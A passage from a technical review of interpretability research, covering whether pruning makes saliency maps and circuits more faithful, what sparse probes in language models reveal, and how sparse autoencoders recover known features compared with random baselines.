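| Saliency method | Highest Gini index | Best ROAD result |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | about 10% pruned | 20% pruned |
| Integrated gradients | about 20% pruned | 50–70% pruned |

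For plain gradients, the Gini index and the ROAD result improved at similar levels of pruning. For integrated gradients, however, the maps were sparsest at about 20% pruning, where the ROAD result was no better than for the unpruned network. By the time the ROAD result peaked, the Gini index had stopped improving and the maps looked noisier again. Even within a single series of networks, sparser maps were not reliably more faithful.

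Suwal and colleagues also looked at concepts, using a method called CRAFT. It cuts images of a class into patches, breaks the patches' activations into a few recurring patterns, and treats each pattern as a concept. It then varies how strongly each pattern is present and measures how much the output changes.

This analysis covered one class, parachutes. In the unpruned network, the most important concept was brightly coloured canopies against a blue sky, and light pruning largely preserved such concepts. At 30% pruning, the top concept mixed different canopies, and the second most important showed water and shoreline. At 70%, most concepts other than the top one mixed unrelated textures, text and structures.

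These changes, which the team judged by eye, concern readability more than faithfulness. If the pruned network uses one pattern for both canopies and shoreline, a blurred concept describes it correctly. The shift could also reflect ordinary variation between training runs. Repeating the analysis on a second unpruned network would test this.

Suwal and colleagues also reported no saliency results for an unpruned network that had gone through the same resets and retraining. They didn't report a test that removed pixels in random order either, so a steeper ROAD curve may mean that the map highlighted the important pixels or that the network had become easier to disrupt.

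### Traffic signs that looked clearer

In *Smaller is Better*, Suwal and colleagues used much lighter pruning, removing between 10% and 20% of the weights in classifiers for American and German traffic signs. They pruned some networks before training and others afterwards, with and without finetuning. They describe the pruned networks' maps as clearer and more focused, for example on the outline of the figure on a pedestrian sign.

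Pruning VGG-16 networks after training left the Gini index within 0.01 of the unpruned network's on both datasets and with all three saliency methods. Pruning before training lowered it, by up to 0.25 on the American signs. The team concludes that pruning makes maps more relevant without concentrating the attribution. This is possible because the Gini index ignores position, but the evidence that relevance improved is partly the team's own visual impression.

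The other evidence comes from ROAD, where accuracy on the American signs generally fell faster for pruned networks. On the German signs, the curves for pruned and unpruned networks overlapped. With SmoothGrad on the American signs, accuracy fell fastest for the three networks pruned before training. Their Gini scores were 0.05, 0.06 and 0.21 below the unpruned network's, so the least sparse maps had the best ROAD results.

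Those three networks were also less accurate to begin with, at 91.3% to 94.5%, compared with 97.6% without pruning, so they may simply have been more fragile. Including networks without finetuning was a useful control, because only pruning can have changed their maps. But the experiments had no unpruned network with equal finetuning, and they didn't test removing pixels in random order. The random order matters for interpreting a ResNet-18 that lost almost no accuracy as its top pixels were removed. Suwal and colleagues took the flat curve as a sign that its maps were unfaithful, but a network that stays accurate when pixels are missing would produce one too.

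### Five levels and a finetuned control

*Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) added both controls and examined much more than saliency maps. The main model was DeiT-III, a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and repeatedly exchanges information between them. Zhang pruned it to 70% and 90% sparsity, mostly with Wanda, and finetuned it for two passes through ImageNet. A control model received the same finetuning without pruning. Accuracy was 83.7% for the original model and 81.6% for the control. The pruned models finetuned on labels reached 80.4% at 70% sparsity and 61.5% at 90%.

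| Level | Measure (simpler or better direction) | Original | Finetuned only | 70% pruned | 90% pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Modularity gap (higher) | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.54 | 1.03 |
| Neurons | Separation of classes (higher) | 0.853 | 0.773 | 0.791 | 0.774 |
| Sparse autoencoder latents | Separation of classes (higher) | 0.687 | 0.673 | 0.661 | – |
| Class circuits | Size, % of nodes (lower) | 15.0 | +0.24 | 15.8 | 15.8 |
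| Saliency maps | Deletion gain over random order (higher) | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.01 |

The control's circuit entry is its difference from the original in percentage points, taken from a separate comparison. The neuron and latent scores range from 0.5 (chance) to 1, where a unit's activation perfectly separates one class from the others.

Finetuning without pruning, the control, lowered the neurons' class-specificity score from 0.853 to 0.773. The score after pruning to 70% was 0.791, so pruning recovered a little of that loss. Without the control, pruning would seem to have made neurons much less specific to a class. Finetuning alone also raised the insertion score from 0.599 to 0.708, partly by making the model more confident. The score at 70% pruning was 0.662, so its rise over the original model can't be credited to pruning. A gentler finetuning, which lowered accuracy by less than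 a percentage point, still changed four of six neuron and saliency measures at least as much as pruning did.

Only the weights clearly became simpler. Zhang adapted the modularity measure from Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, which treats neurons as points joined by lines whose thickness is the size of the weight. An algorithm divides the points into groups X₁ to Xₖ with as little weight as possible running between them. The normalised cut is

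$$\text{n-cut}=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{W(X_i,\bar X_i)}{\text{vol}(X_i)}$$

where the numerator is the weight leaving group i and the denominator is the total weight attached to its neurons. If each of two groups has a total of 10 and 1 of it leaves, the cut is 0.2. If shuffling the weights raises the cut to 1, the modularity gap is 0.8.

Pruning 70% of the weights doubled the gap, and pruning 90% nearly quadrupled it. Most of the increase at 70% came from the positions of the deleted weights, since the gap was only 0.33 when the shuffled copies kept those positions. The effect may not extend to every architecture, because Filan and colleagues found that pruning did not make small convolutional networks more modular than their shuffled copies.

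### Making circuits comparable

Zhang's class circuit is a set of nodes that can reproduce the model's decision on whether an image belongs to a given class. A node is an activation or a group of activations inside the transformer, and there are 74,160 of them. Zhang mean-ablates every node outside the circuit. The search gives each node a number mᵢ, keeps the node if the number is positive, and minimises

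$$\mathcal{L}(m)=\mathbb{E}_x\,\text{CE}\big(z^m(x),y(x)\big)+\lambda\sum_i\sigma(m_i)$$

The first term measures how badly the circuit predicts the full model's decision y(x). The second is a smooth count of the nodes kept, and λ sets how strongly the search favours small circuits.

A search of this kind can find rules that the model does not use, as greedy pruning of neurons did in VGG-16. Zhang showed this by training masks on false labels that assigned images of an unrelated class to the target class. The masked model kept 19% of the original model's nodes and followed the false rule on 92.9% of new images. Zhang therefore trained the main circuits on the model's own decisions rather than on labels.

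The search either keeps or removes each node, so it cannot amplify one directly, but the transformer's LayerNorm steps can. LayerNorm divides a set of activations by their spread. If the spread is 10, an activation of 2 becomes 0.2. If ablation reduces the spread to 4, the same activation becomes 0.5, and a few surviving nodes can compensate for many missing ones. *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) had raised doubts about language-model circuits partly because of this effect. Zhang's LayerNorm clamp prevents it by dividing by the full model's spread whenever that is larger, so the activation in the example stays at 0.2.

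Circuits also need to be equally accurate before their sizes mean anything, because a careless circuit can be smaller. Zhang measured accuracy with Cohen's κ, which corrects the observed agreement pₒ for the agreement pₑ expected by chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

κ measures agreement beyond what chance would produce. If a model assigns 10 of 100 images to a class, a circuit that always outputs "no" matches the model 90% of the time but has a κ of 0. For each class, Zhang found the lowest κ among the compared models' circuits and trimmed the other circuits until their κ matched it. The average κ was 0.69, so the circuits reproduce the models' decisions well but imperfectly.

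### Circuits that did not shrink

Under these conditions, the four Wanda-pruned models had larger circuits than the original model, by 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points of all nodes, averaged over 100 classes. That is roughly 420 to 620 more nodes than the original's 11,100 or so. In the separate comparison, finetuning alone enlarged the circuits by 0.24 points, and pruning to 70% added another 0.58. Magnitude pruning to 70% enlarged them by 2.12 points.

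The pruned networks' circuits did contain fewer weights than the original's, about a third as many at 70% pruning and a ninth as many at 90%. But pruning had removed weights throughout the network, and the circuits held a slightly larger share of those that remained, 24.2% at 70% pruning and 24.9% at 90%, compared with 22.8% in the original. The circuits for different classes also did not become more separate.

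The growth is small and depends on the method. Without the clamp, pruned circuits looked smaller than the original's in a check on 20 classes, although the difference could have been chance. They looked smaller because the original's circuits relied more on LayerNorm's amplification and lost more accuracy when Zhang removed the clamp. Replacing ablated nodes with values from other images, instead of averages, left no clear difference at 90% pruning. The evidence against a reduction is stronger than the evidence for an increase, since none of the alternative settings gave a clear decrease.

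The absolute sizes are even less certain. Changing λ moved the original model's average circuit size from 20.6% of the nodes to 7.5%. Two searches with the same settings found circuits of similar size, but only 65% of the nodes that appeared in either circuit appeared in both. Because the nodes that make up the explanation vary between searches, Zhang compares circuit sizes and not lists of nodes.

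### Restoring the deleted weights

A circuit that reproduces a decision under ablation might still miss what the model normally depends on. To check this, Zhang pruned the original model to 70% without finetuning and measured how far each class's log-probability fell. Zhang then restored deleted weights that connected nodes in that class's circuit from the original model, and measured how much of the fall this reversed.

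Summed over the 100 classes, restoring these weights undid 93% of the damage from Wanda and 81% of the damage from magnitude pruning. Restoring the same number of weights from other classes' circuits or between random nodes undid at most 42%. For American alligators, accuracy had dropped from 92% to 48%, and restoring the class's own circuit brought it back to 92%.

Zhang also tested whether the circuits worked only because their weights were in influential places, by restoring weights outside the circuit from the same layers and with similar pruning scores. When exactly the same number of weights was restored, the circuit undid 94% of the damage from Wanda pruning and the control undid 8%. Restoring weights chosen individually by their importance to the class worked better than the other controls but undid no more than about two thirds of the damage.

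This is good evidence that the original model's circuits are faithful. The search used mean ablation and no pruned models, yet its results predicted which deletions had harmed each class. The test mainly shows that restoring the circuit is nearly sufficient to repair a class. The circuit's deleted weights are only about 5% of the weights in these layers, and deleted weights outside the circuit are roughly another 65%. If restoring all the deleted weights outside the circuit also repaired the class, which it might, the circuit would not be necessary. Zhang also did not run the test on the pruned models' own circuits.

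Even if the circuits are faithful, no one could read a list of 11,000 nodes for one class as an explanation, although the list is small compared with the whole network.

### Lower deletion scores without better maps

Zhang's results for one saliency method show how pruning can lower the deletion score, which normally counts as an improvement, without making the map any better.

| Model | Map's order | Random order | Difference |
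|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.216 | 0.394 | 0.18 |
| Finetuned only | 0.210 | 0.385 | 0.18 |
| 50% pruned | 0.205 | 0.389 | 0.18 |
| 70% pruned | 0.180 | 0.317 | 0.14 |
| 90% pruned | 0.084 | 0.093 | 0.01 |

The model pruned to 90% has by far the best score, but deleting pixels at random gives almost the same score because the model loses confidence whichever pixels are removed. It is just as sensitive to internal changes. Replacing a random 10% of its nodes with their average values left it with 2% of its accuracy, compared with 76% for the original model.

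Subtracting the two scores has a drawback, because a map has little room to improve on a random score of only 0.093. As a proportion of the random score, the map's advantage is 45% for the original model, 43% at 70% pruning and 10% at 90%. By that measure, the maps were about as good as the original's at 70% pruning and much worse at 90%.

Lower confidence can also change a score in the opposite direction. If a model starts with less confidence, that confidence has less room to fall, which limits the model's comprehensiveness score. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) reports that removing attention layers from two language models reduced comprehensiveness, and attributes this partly to lower average confidence.

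### How far the studies conflict

The results on saliency maps conflict less than they seem to, because Suwal and colleagues found their gains for plain gradients at 10% to 20% pruning, while Zhang's main comparisons start at 70%. In Zhang's tests at 10% to 50% pruning, the deletion scores for the map and for a random order both changed little. Fragility is therefore more likely to explain the gains with integrated gradients at 50% to 70% pruning than the gains at lighter pruning. ROAD's natural-looking fill may also reduce the effect of fragility, but measuring that reduction would require testing a random order on the same ResNet-18.

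Architecture may explain some of the remaining difference. In *When Does Pruning Benefit Vision Representations?*, Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2025) measured how much of a map's attribution fell on the labelled object. In convolutional networks, this share held steady or rose with pruning. Both the share and accuracy improved at 15% pruning for ResNet-18 and 25.8% for ResNet-50. In vision transformers, the share mostly fell, although it stayed stable for some types of map. These results fit both Suwal's gains and Zhang's lack of them, but the pruned networks also received more training than the unpruned ones.

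Attribution that falls on the object is also weak evidence of faithfulness. In one of Cassano and colleagues' examples, a ResNet-50 mistook a photograph of a fish for a sturgeon, then for a chameleon and finally for a Komodo dragon as pruning increased. Its attribution maps increasingly highlighted scales and the pattern of a net. The maps may have accurately described a network that was making worse decisions.

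Using a pruned model to explain the original is risky because the two can give different predictions. In Zhang's experiments, models at 70% pruning gave the same top prediction as the original on 88% to 91% of images, about as often as the finetuned control did. At 90% pruning they agreed on only 65% to 67%, so about a third of the explanations would be for a prediction the original didn't make.

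Zhang's circuit results seem to conflict with *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025), in which sparsely trained language models had circuits with about 16 times fewer connections. But Zhang counted nodes, not connections, in an image classifier that had learned with all its weights before it was pruned. Zhang hypothesises that training with few connections can organise the computation around them, whereas pruning removes weights from a computation that is already organised. Training the same vision transformer with sparse weights from the start would test this hypothesis.

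## Probes restricted to a few neurons

Zhang's neuron scores measured how well one neuron's activation separates a class of images from the rest. Sparse probes extend this to small groups of neurons, and researchers often use them to find where a language model represents a property such as "this text is in French". Each probe gives a short list of neurons that predict the property well. But a probe can be accurate even if the model doesn't use those neurons, because probing doesn't test what the model does with them.

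### How a sparse probe works

A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on a model's activations to predict a property of the input, leaving the model unchanged. A k-sparse probe may use at most k of a layer's units. Let aᵢ be the layer's activations on text i, and let yᵢ be 1 if the text has the property and −1 if it does not. The researcher looks for the weights w and offset b that solve

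$$\min_{w,b}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\left(1+e^{-y_i(w^{\top}a_i+b)}\right)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\lVert w\rVert_0\le k$$

The sum penalises wrong or unconfident predictions, and ‖w‖₀ counts the nonzero weights. The objective resembles the one for pruning a pathway, except that it doesn't include the model's output, which pruning is meant to reproduce.

A layer of 2,048 neurons contains about 1.4 billion sets of three, so researchers rarely try every subset. They usually rank the neurons, keep the top k and train the classifier on those. The simplest ranking uses the mean difference, a neuron's average activation on texts with the property minus its average on texts without it. Researchers can also penalize the total size of the classifier's weights, which drives many of them to zero. They then lower k and measure the accuracy. If accuracy has barely fallen at k = 1, a single neuron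 carries nearly all the information the probe needs.

Suppose neurons A and B both have an activation of 1 on French text and 0 on English text. The rest of the model adds three times A's activation to the score of a French next word and does not use B.

| | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 1 | 1 |
| Accuracy of a probe on this neuron alone | 100% | 100% |
| Fall in the French score when ablated on French text | 3 | 0 |

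A probe on either neuron alone is perfectly accurate, as is a probe on both, so the choice at k = 1 is arbitrary. If A does not fire on one French text in a hundred, its mean difference drops to 0.99 and the probe selects B. More data would not change the selection, because B is the better predictor.

### What sparse probes found in language models

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) proposed sparse probing as a way to locate properties in large language models. They probed the neurons in the fully connected layers of seven Pythia models, which ranged from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The probes covered over 100 properties, including the language of a text, parts of speech, two-word phrases and facts about people.

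One neuron was often enough for a good prediction. The team measured this with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged examples that have the property) and recall (the share of examples with the property that the probe flags). In the best layer for each property, the neuron with the largest mean difference scored 0.832 on average, compared with 0.573 for a random neuron. With eight neurons, the scores were 0.890 for those with the largest mean differences and 0.755 for random ones. An algorithm that searches for the provably best subset reached 0.902 with eight, but took 53 seconds instead of 0.3. Because eight random neurons scored 0.755, a fairly high probe score is weak evidence about any particular neuron.

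In early layers, the neurons that detected phrases such as "social security" also responded to many unrelated phrases, a sign of superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has neurons. No single neuron reliably identified "social security" across ordinary text, but the summed activations of three neurons separated it almost perfectly from the other word combinations the team checked. Some neurons in middle layers seemed to respond to only one context, such as French text or code in the Go programming language. Larger models represented properties with fewer neurons on average, though some properties did not change and others split into finer ones.

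Gurnee and colleagues tested the context neurons by ablation. In the smallest model, setting one neuron to zero raised the loss (a measure of prediction error) on French text by 8% on average and barely affected other contexts, which is good evidence that the model used the neuron. In the largest model, ablating one neuron raised the loss by only 0.2%, so a single neuron is at most a small part of how that model handles French.

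Single neurons also predicted a person's gender and occupation, and whether the person was alive, but in this case ablating them hardly affected the model's ability to answer questions about these facts. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that an earlier layer may have already computed the fact, which would make these neurons like B in the example. Alternatively, other neurons may compensate for the ablated one, as backup heads do.

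Their claims about phrases and model size have less causal support. The evidence for superposition comes from activations and a pattern in the early layers' weights, and the evidence about model size comes from probe accuracy.

The results also depend on how researchers choose the negative examples, which lack the property. If a dataset contrasts politicians' names with random words, the probe may find a neuron for people in general. One neuron had an F1 score above 0.95 for detecting the titles of scientific papers, yet titles accounted for less than half of its activations. The rest were on section headings, which were too rare among the random negative examples to lower the score much.

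Some properties could not be detected accurately from a few neurons. For example, sparse probes did poorly at telling true statements from false ones, and accuracy kept improving until it reached 90% with about 1,024 neurons. Gurnee and colleagues think even that probe had probably detected the model's response to an unexpected ending rather than a representation of truth.

### Whether autoencoder latents make better probes

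If superposition makes individual neurons hard to interpret, a short list might be better drawn from the latents of a sparse autoencoder. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether these latents also make better predictors. They collected 113 yes-or-no datasets for tasks such as identifying spam or front-page headlines, and ran the texts through Gemma-2-9B, a language model from Google.

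Each SAE probe was a classifier trained on the top 16 or 128 latents, ranked by mean difference at the last token (the last word or part of a word). The competing probes used the model's raw activations, with no limit on the number of units. They included ordinary logistic regression, logistic regression on compressed activations, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network.

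In the main comparison, the team tried every available method, kept the one that did best on validation data and applied it to new data. They did this with and without SAE probes among the options to see whether including them improved the final result. With plenty of balanced data, an SAE probe did best on validation data for 14 of the 113 datasets, but adding SAE probes slightly lowered average performance on new data. SAE probes gave no average improvement with scarce data or unbalanced classes either. When the team deliberately corrupted some of the labels, they compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression and again found no advantage. The main results were similar on a second model, Llama-3.1-8B.

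Earlier work at Anthropic had found that SAE probes had a small advantage when they used each latent's maximum over all the tokens in a text. Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on a sample of their datasets, and the share on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. They then let the raw-activation probes learn how much weight to give each token, and the SAE probes' share fell to 8.7%. Much of the apparent advantage had therefore come from comparing SAE probes with a weak baseline.

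Short lists were also fragile. One latent detected the phrase "living room" in English with an AUC of 0.99. (AUC is the probability that a probe ranks a random example with the property above a random one without it, so guessing gives 0.5.) When the researchers translated the texts into French, the AUC fell to 0.64, and the latent did not respond to the French phrase. A label such as "living rooms" is easy to read but would lead a reader to expect the wrong behaviour in French.

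A single latent did better on a dataset of sentences labelled for grammar. It often classified sentences labelled grammatical as ungrammatical, and many of those labels turned out to be wrong. Logistic regression found similar labelling errors. On the mislabelled sentences alone, the single latent was the most accurate, followed by a 128-latent probe and then logistic regression. Part of this advantage is automatic, because a probe is right about a mislabelled sentence only when it disagrees with the label, and a probe that fits the training labels loosely disagrees more often. Across all the sentences, the three were about equally accurate.

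These results are more about usefulness than faithfulness. A model could use a latent even if that latent is no better than raw activations for training a classifier, and Kantamneni and colleagues note that even the model's true variables might give a probe only a mild advantage. The experiments do show that shorter lists of latents lost information, since performance rose on nearly all the datasets as the probe used more latents.

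### What SAE benchmarks can distinguish

Researchers also use sparse probing to decide which SAEs are better. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited six quality measures from SAEBench, the standard collection of such tests. Chanin repeated each measure with different random seeds and tracked the scores as SAEs trained. Chanin also compared some of the measures with a known answer, by training 35 SAEs on artificial activations built from 16,384 known features and calculating how well each SAE recovered them.

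Two measures failed, targeted probe perturbation and spurious correlation removal. Targeted probe perturbation trains probes for related classes, such as different professions, and ablates the latents that matter most to one probe. With a good SAE, this should damage that probe without harming the others. Spurious correlation removal starts with a probe that has learned to confuse two properties, such as profession and gender. It ablates the latents most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears.

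With the usual ten latents, targeted probe perturbation scores were close to zero, and changing the random seed altered them by about 39% of their average. On the artificial data, they had almost no correlation (−0.03) with how well an SAE had recovered the known features. For spurious correlation removal, that correlation was 0.65 with ten latents but −0.64 with 500, so better SAEs tended to score worse with 500. Even with ten, 11 of the 35 trained SAEs scored higher than an artificial one that recovered its features perfectly. When SAEs were trained on a real language model, both scores with 500 latents fell as training progressed.

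The most reliable measure was sae-probes, which averages sparse-probe accuracy over the 113 datasets from Kantamneni and colleagues. Its scores varied by only about 0.2% between seeds. It separated four SAEs that differed substantially in design or sparsity, but it separated four close variants of one design less reliably. Chanin trained each variant from three random starts. With one latent per probe, differences between the variants explained 27% of the variation in scores, and the rest came from the random start and fluctuations during training. With 16 latents, a different variant scored highest for each random start.

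Sparse probing accuracy can also approach its maximum when an SAE matches the true features only imperfectly. On the artificial data, probes with 16 latents detected single features with over 99% accuracy for almost every SAE, although the SAEs' average match to the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79, where 1 is a perfect match.

More importantly for faithfulness, sae-probes tests only an SAE's encoder, which turns the model's activations into latents, and not its decoder, which turns latents back into activations. Chanin shuffled the decoder of a real SAE so that each latent wrote the wrong direction back into the model. The SAE's sae-probes score stayed at 0.881 because the measure only reads latents. Its score on RAVEL, which edits latents and checks the model's own answers, fell from 0.697 to 0.290. The two failed measures also dropped to about zero, so they can detect a broken decoder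 even though they rank working SAEs badly. sae-probes therefore reliably measures how well latents predict properties, but it doesn't measure what happens when someone changes the latents.

### Why a decodable property may go unused

A probe's accuracy depends only on the input labels and the part of the model up to the layer it reads. Replacing every later weight with a random number would make the model's output meaningless, but the probe would still select the same units and score the same. Adebayo and colleagues treated this kind of insensitivity as a failure in saliency maps, and a probe's design guarantees it.

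Unused units can carry a property for several reasons. One is that a unit may respond to something that accompanies the property in the dataset. In one dataset from Kantamneni and colleagues, a latent that responded mainly to punctuation distinguished human from AI-written text with an AUC of 0.82. The AI texts were more likely to end in a full stop and the human ones in a space. The latent may well affect what the model writes next, but the result doesn't show whether the model represents who wrote a text.

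A unit may also carry information that later layers ignore, like neuron B, or the probe may compute a property that the model doesn't. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a model with one direction for "red" and another for "triangle". A linear probe that adds the two can detect red triangles even if the model never combines them. Sparsity helps here because a probe limited to a few units is less able to construct such a property. The limit does not help with the other two problems, and in the example with neurons A and B, it forces the probe to leave one out.

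### Attributions for a probe tested on the model

Explaining the probe in more detail doesn't remove this gap. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, trained probes on SAE latents from GPT-2 Small to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. They then used SHAP, which divides a prediction among its inputs by averaging each input's effect over every order in which the inputs could be added. For a linear probe, the attribution of latent j is simply

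$$\phi_j(x)=w_j\,(x_j-\mu_j)$$

where wⱼ is the probe's weight, xⱼ the latent's activation and μⱼ its average over a background sample. A latent with a weight of 2, an activation of 3 and an average of 1 gets an attribution of 4. This is an exact account of the probe, but it contains nothing about GPT-2's later layers.

Xie and Al-Moubayed tested whether the attributions also described GPT-2 by changing individual latents and measuring the probability of "wonderful" relative to "awful" as the next word. They tested 116 latents that were active fairly often and had nonzero weights in the linear probe. The size of a latent's average SHAP value correlated weakly with the size of its effect (0.256 for the linear probe and 0.279 for a small neural network). The sign of the average SHAP value did not predict the direction of the effect, but the linear probe's raw weights predicted it moderately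 well, with a correlation of 0.410.

The formula for the average SHAP value may explain why it failed to predict direction. The average is the weight multiplied by the difference between a latent's mean activation in the test sentences and in the background sample. Both samples came from the same dataset, so the difference should be close to zero, and its sign depends largely on which 100 sentences were used as the background. SHAP values for individual sentences avoid this problem, and they predicted direction slightly better than chance.

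Across all latents, those individual values also predicted which latents had large effects when ablated much better than the averages did. For the linear probe, the correlations were 0.414 for the individual values and −0.269 for the averages. Most of that advantage came from distinguishing silent latents from active ones, since ablating a silent latent does nothing. Among active latents alone, the correlations were 0.202 and 0.285, respectively, and the difference could have been due to chance.

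Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences in ways that should change their sentiment, either adding a clause such as "it was wonderful" to a neutral sentence or deleting a sentence's only sentiment word. They then tested whether SHAP gave higher attributions to latents whose activations had changed than to randomly chosen ones, and whether the attributions predicted the effects of ablating those latents.

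| Edit | Finding the changed latents (AUC, chance = 0.5) | Correlation with ablation effects |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment clause added | 0.792 | 0.536 |
| Sentiment word deleted | 0.520 | 0.254 |

SHAP did well above chance at finding the latents that an addition had changed, but was close to chance for deletions, where its correlation with ablation effects was also much weaker. The deletions did affect GPT-2, whose preference moved in the expected direction in 77% of cases, compared with 70% for additions. Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many latents.

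The set-up may also have favoured additions over deletions. The researchers ablated latents in the edited sentence, where a latent that had responded to the deleted word is likely to be inactive. They also read activations only at the last token, which is right next to an added sentiment word but may be far from where a word was deleted. Moving the word to the end of the sentence before deleting it would show how much its position matters.

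### Using probes to find candidates

The strongest argument for sparse probes is that they make causal tests practical. The largest model that Gurnee and colleagues studied has 524,288 neurons, and ablating each one on a large sample of text would take a lot of compute. Once the activations are available, ranking neurons by mean difference takes a fraction of a second per layer and leaves a handful to ablate. Activation times gradient also takes little compute, but it requires choosing an output to explain. With a probe, researchers can start from a property, such as whether text is in French, before they know which outputs depend on it.

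This worked as intended for the French neurons. The probe picked them out, and ablation confirmed that they mattered. The neurons for facts about people were equally reasonable candidates, but the ablation results kept the researchers from claiming too much about them.

A candidate list can still miss the important neuron, as when the probe picks B and leaves out A. Gurnee and colleagues recommend removing the selected neurons and probing again to find redundant ones. In the example, the second round finds A, and ablating A and B separately then shows which one the model uses. If each neuron can compensate for the loss of the other, the researcher also has to ablate them together. Repeating the probe helps less when a property is spread over a thousand neurons, or when the neuron that matters correlates only weakly with the researcher's label.

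## Sparse autoencoder features against random baselines

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its dictionary from a model's activations alone, without the labels, such as "French", that a probe needs. Researchers often treat the SAE's latents as features that the model uses, largely because a few latents at a time can rebuild the activations well. Experiments in 2026 tested this inference on artificial data with known features, and on SAEs with some parts kept at or near random values. Good reconstruction turned out to be weak evidence that the model uses these features, and the partly random SAEs scored almost as high as fully trained ones on several standard quality measures.

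### Superposition and how autoencoders try to undo it

A layer with n neurons has only n perpendicular directions, but a model may have many more features to represent. According to the superposition hypothesis, the model gives each feature its own direction and lets the directions overlap. An activation vector x is then a sum

$$x=\sum_{j=1}^{m}a_j f_j$$

where fⱼ is the direction of feature j, aⱼ is how strongly the feature is present, and m is much larger than n.

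This works only if few features are present at once. Suppose two neurons represent three features whose directions are 120 degrees apart. If only the first feature is present, at strength 1, the dot products of the activation with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Setting negative values to zero recovers the feature exactly. If the first two are both present at strength 1, the dot products are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so each appears at half its true strength.

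An SAE tries to recover the aⱼ and fⱼ from many examples of x. It has an encoder and a decoder, which Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues set out in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) as

$$z=f(W^{\text{enc}}x+b^{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat{x}=W^{\text{dec}}z+b^{\text{dec}}$$

The encoder turns the activation into a long list z with one entry per latent, most of them zero. Each column of the decoder matrix is one latent's direction, and the decoder adds up the directions of the active latents to produce the reconstruction x̂. The traditional training loss is

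$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_x\left[\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert z\rVert_1\right]$$

The first term penalises reconstruction error, and the second penalises the total activation of the latents, which drives many of them to zero.

The penalty also shrinks the latents that stay active. If one latent has to reconstruct a value of 3 and λ is 1, the loss (3 − z)² + z is lowest at z = 2.5. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) measured this effect in a small artificial model by fixing which latents were active and re-optimising their values. The values rose by 22.5% on average in an SAE trained with the penalty.

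TopK SAEs avoid the shrinkage by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k highest-scoring latents for each input. In Bal's test, their latent values hardly changed. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch of inputs instead. Suppose k is 2 and two inputs produce scores of 9, 8, 7 and 3, 2, 1. TopK keeps 9 and 8 from the first input and 3 and 2 from the second. BatchTopK keeps the four highest scores overall (9, 8, 7 and 3), so an input with more in it can use more latents. After training, BatchTopK selects latents with a fixed threshold. A third design, JumpReLU, learns a separate threshold for each latent.

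All these designs assume that an SAE with only a few active latents could not rebuild the activation well unless its directions matched the model's own features. This assumption can fail. Suppose a model's true features are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and an activation is (3, 4). The true code has two active latents, with values of 3 and 4. But one latent pointing along (0.6, 0.8) with a value of 5 rebuilds the activation just as well. This code is sparser and its penalty is 5 instead of 7, so its loss is lower than the true code's. That latent suits only activations in the ratio 3 to 4, but an SAE has tens of thousands of latents, enough to include many such combinations.

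### Known features that training missed

Korznikov and colleagues tested the inference on artificial activations that they built from known features. They drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and made each activation by adding up about 20 of them with random strengths. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones, so both settings matched the truth. The researchers measured reconstruction by explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect copy and 0 for a guess that always gives the average:

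$$\text{EV}=1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert x-\mathbb{E}[x]\rVert_2^2}$$

They measured recovery as the cosine of the angle between each true feature and the latent closest to it in direction. The cosine is 1 when the two directions are identical.

When all the features were equally common, BatchTopK explained about 0.67 of the variance, but only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. JumpReLU and Matryoshka (which uses nested dictionaries) also recovered almost none of them, while TopK recovered 99.9%. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's strict limit on the number of active latents for each input allows fewer alternative solutions.

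A reconstruction score of 0.67 is a warning sign here, because the data contained no noise and the true features could have reconstructed almost all of it. Nobody knows the best achievable score for a real model, so a researcher who saw 0.67 there could not tell from the score that the SAE had failed.

In a more realistic version, some features were thousands of times as common as others. All four designs explained about 0.71 of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most common. The result is slightly better than these percentages suggest, because with the frequencies the researchers used, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all appearances, and the most common 43% for nearly 99%. An SAE that recovered only the top 8% would have a matching latent for about half the features in a typical input,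 but would miss nearly all the rare ones.

The artificial features also appeared independently of one another, which real ones probably do not. Korznikov and colleagues repeated the test on a benchmark with correlated features and again found a gap between reconstruction and feature recovery. TopK with 20 active latents and BatchTopK with 100 explained almost the same fraction of variance (0.897 and 0.891), but the average cosine similarity between a true feature and its closest latent was 0.644 for TopK and 0.489 for BatchTopK.

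### How many latents to keep active

In Bal's artificial model, reconstruction can even improve while feature recovery gets worse. The model compresses 32 features into 8 dimensions and represents 22 of them well. Bal trained TopK SAEs with 128 latents on it, three for each value of k, and counted a feature as recovered if its absolute cosine similarity with a latent was at least 0.90.

| Active latents (k) | Reconstruction error | Features recovered |
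|---|---|---|
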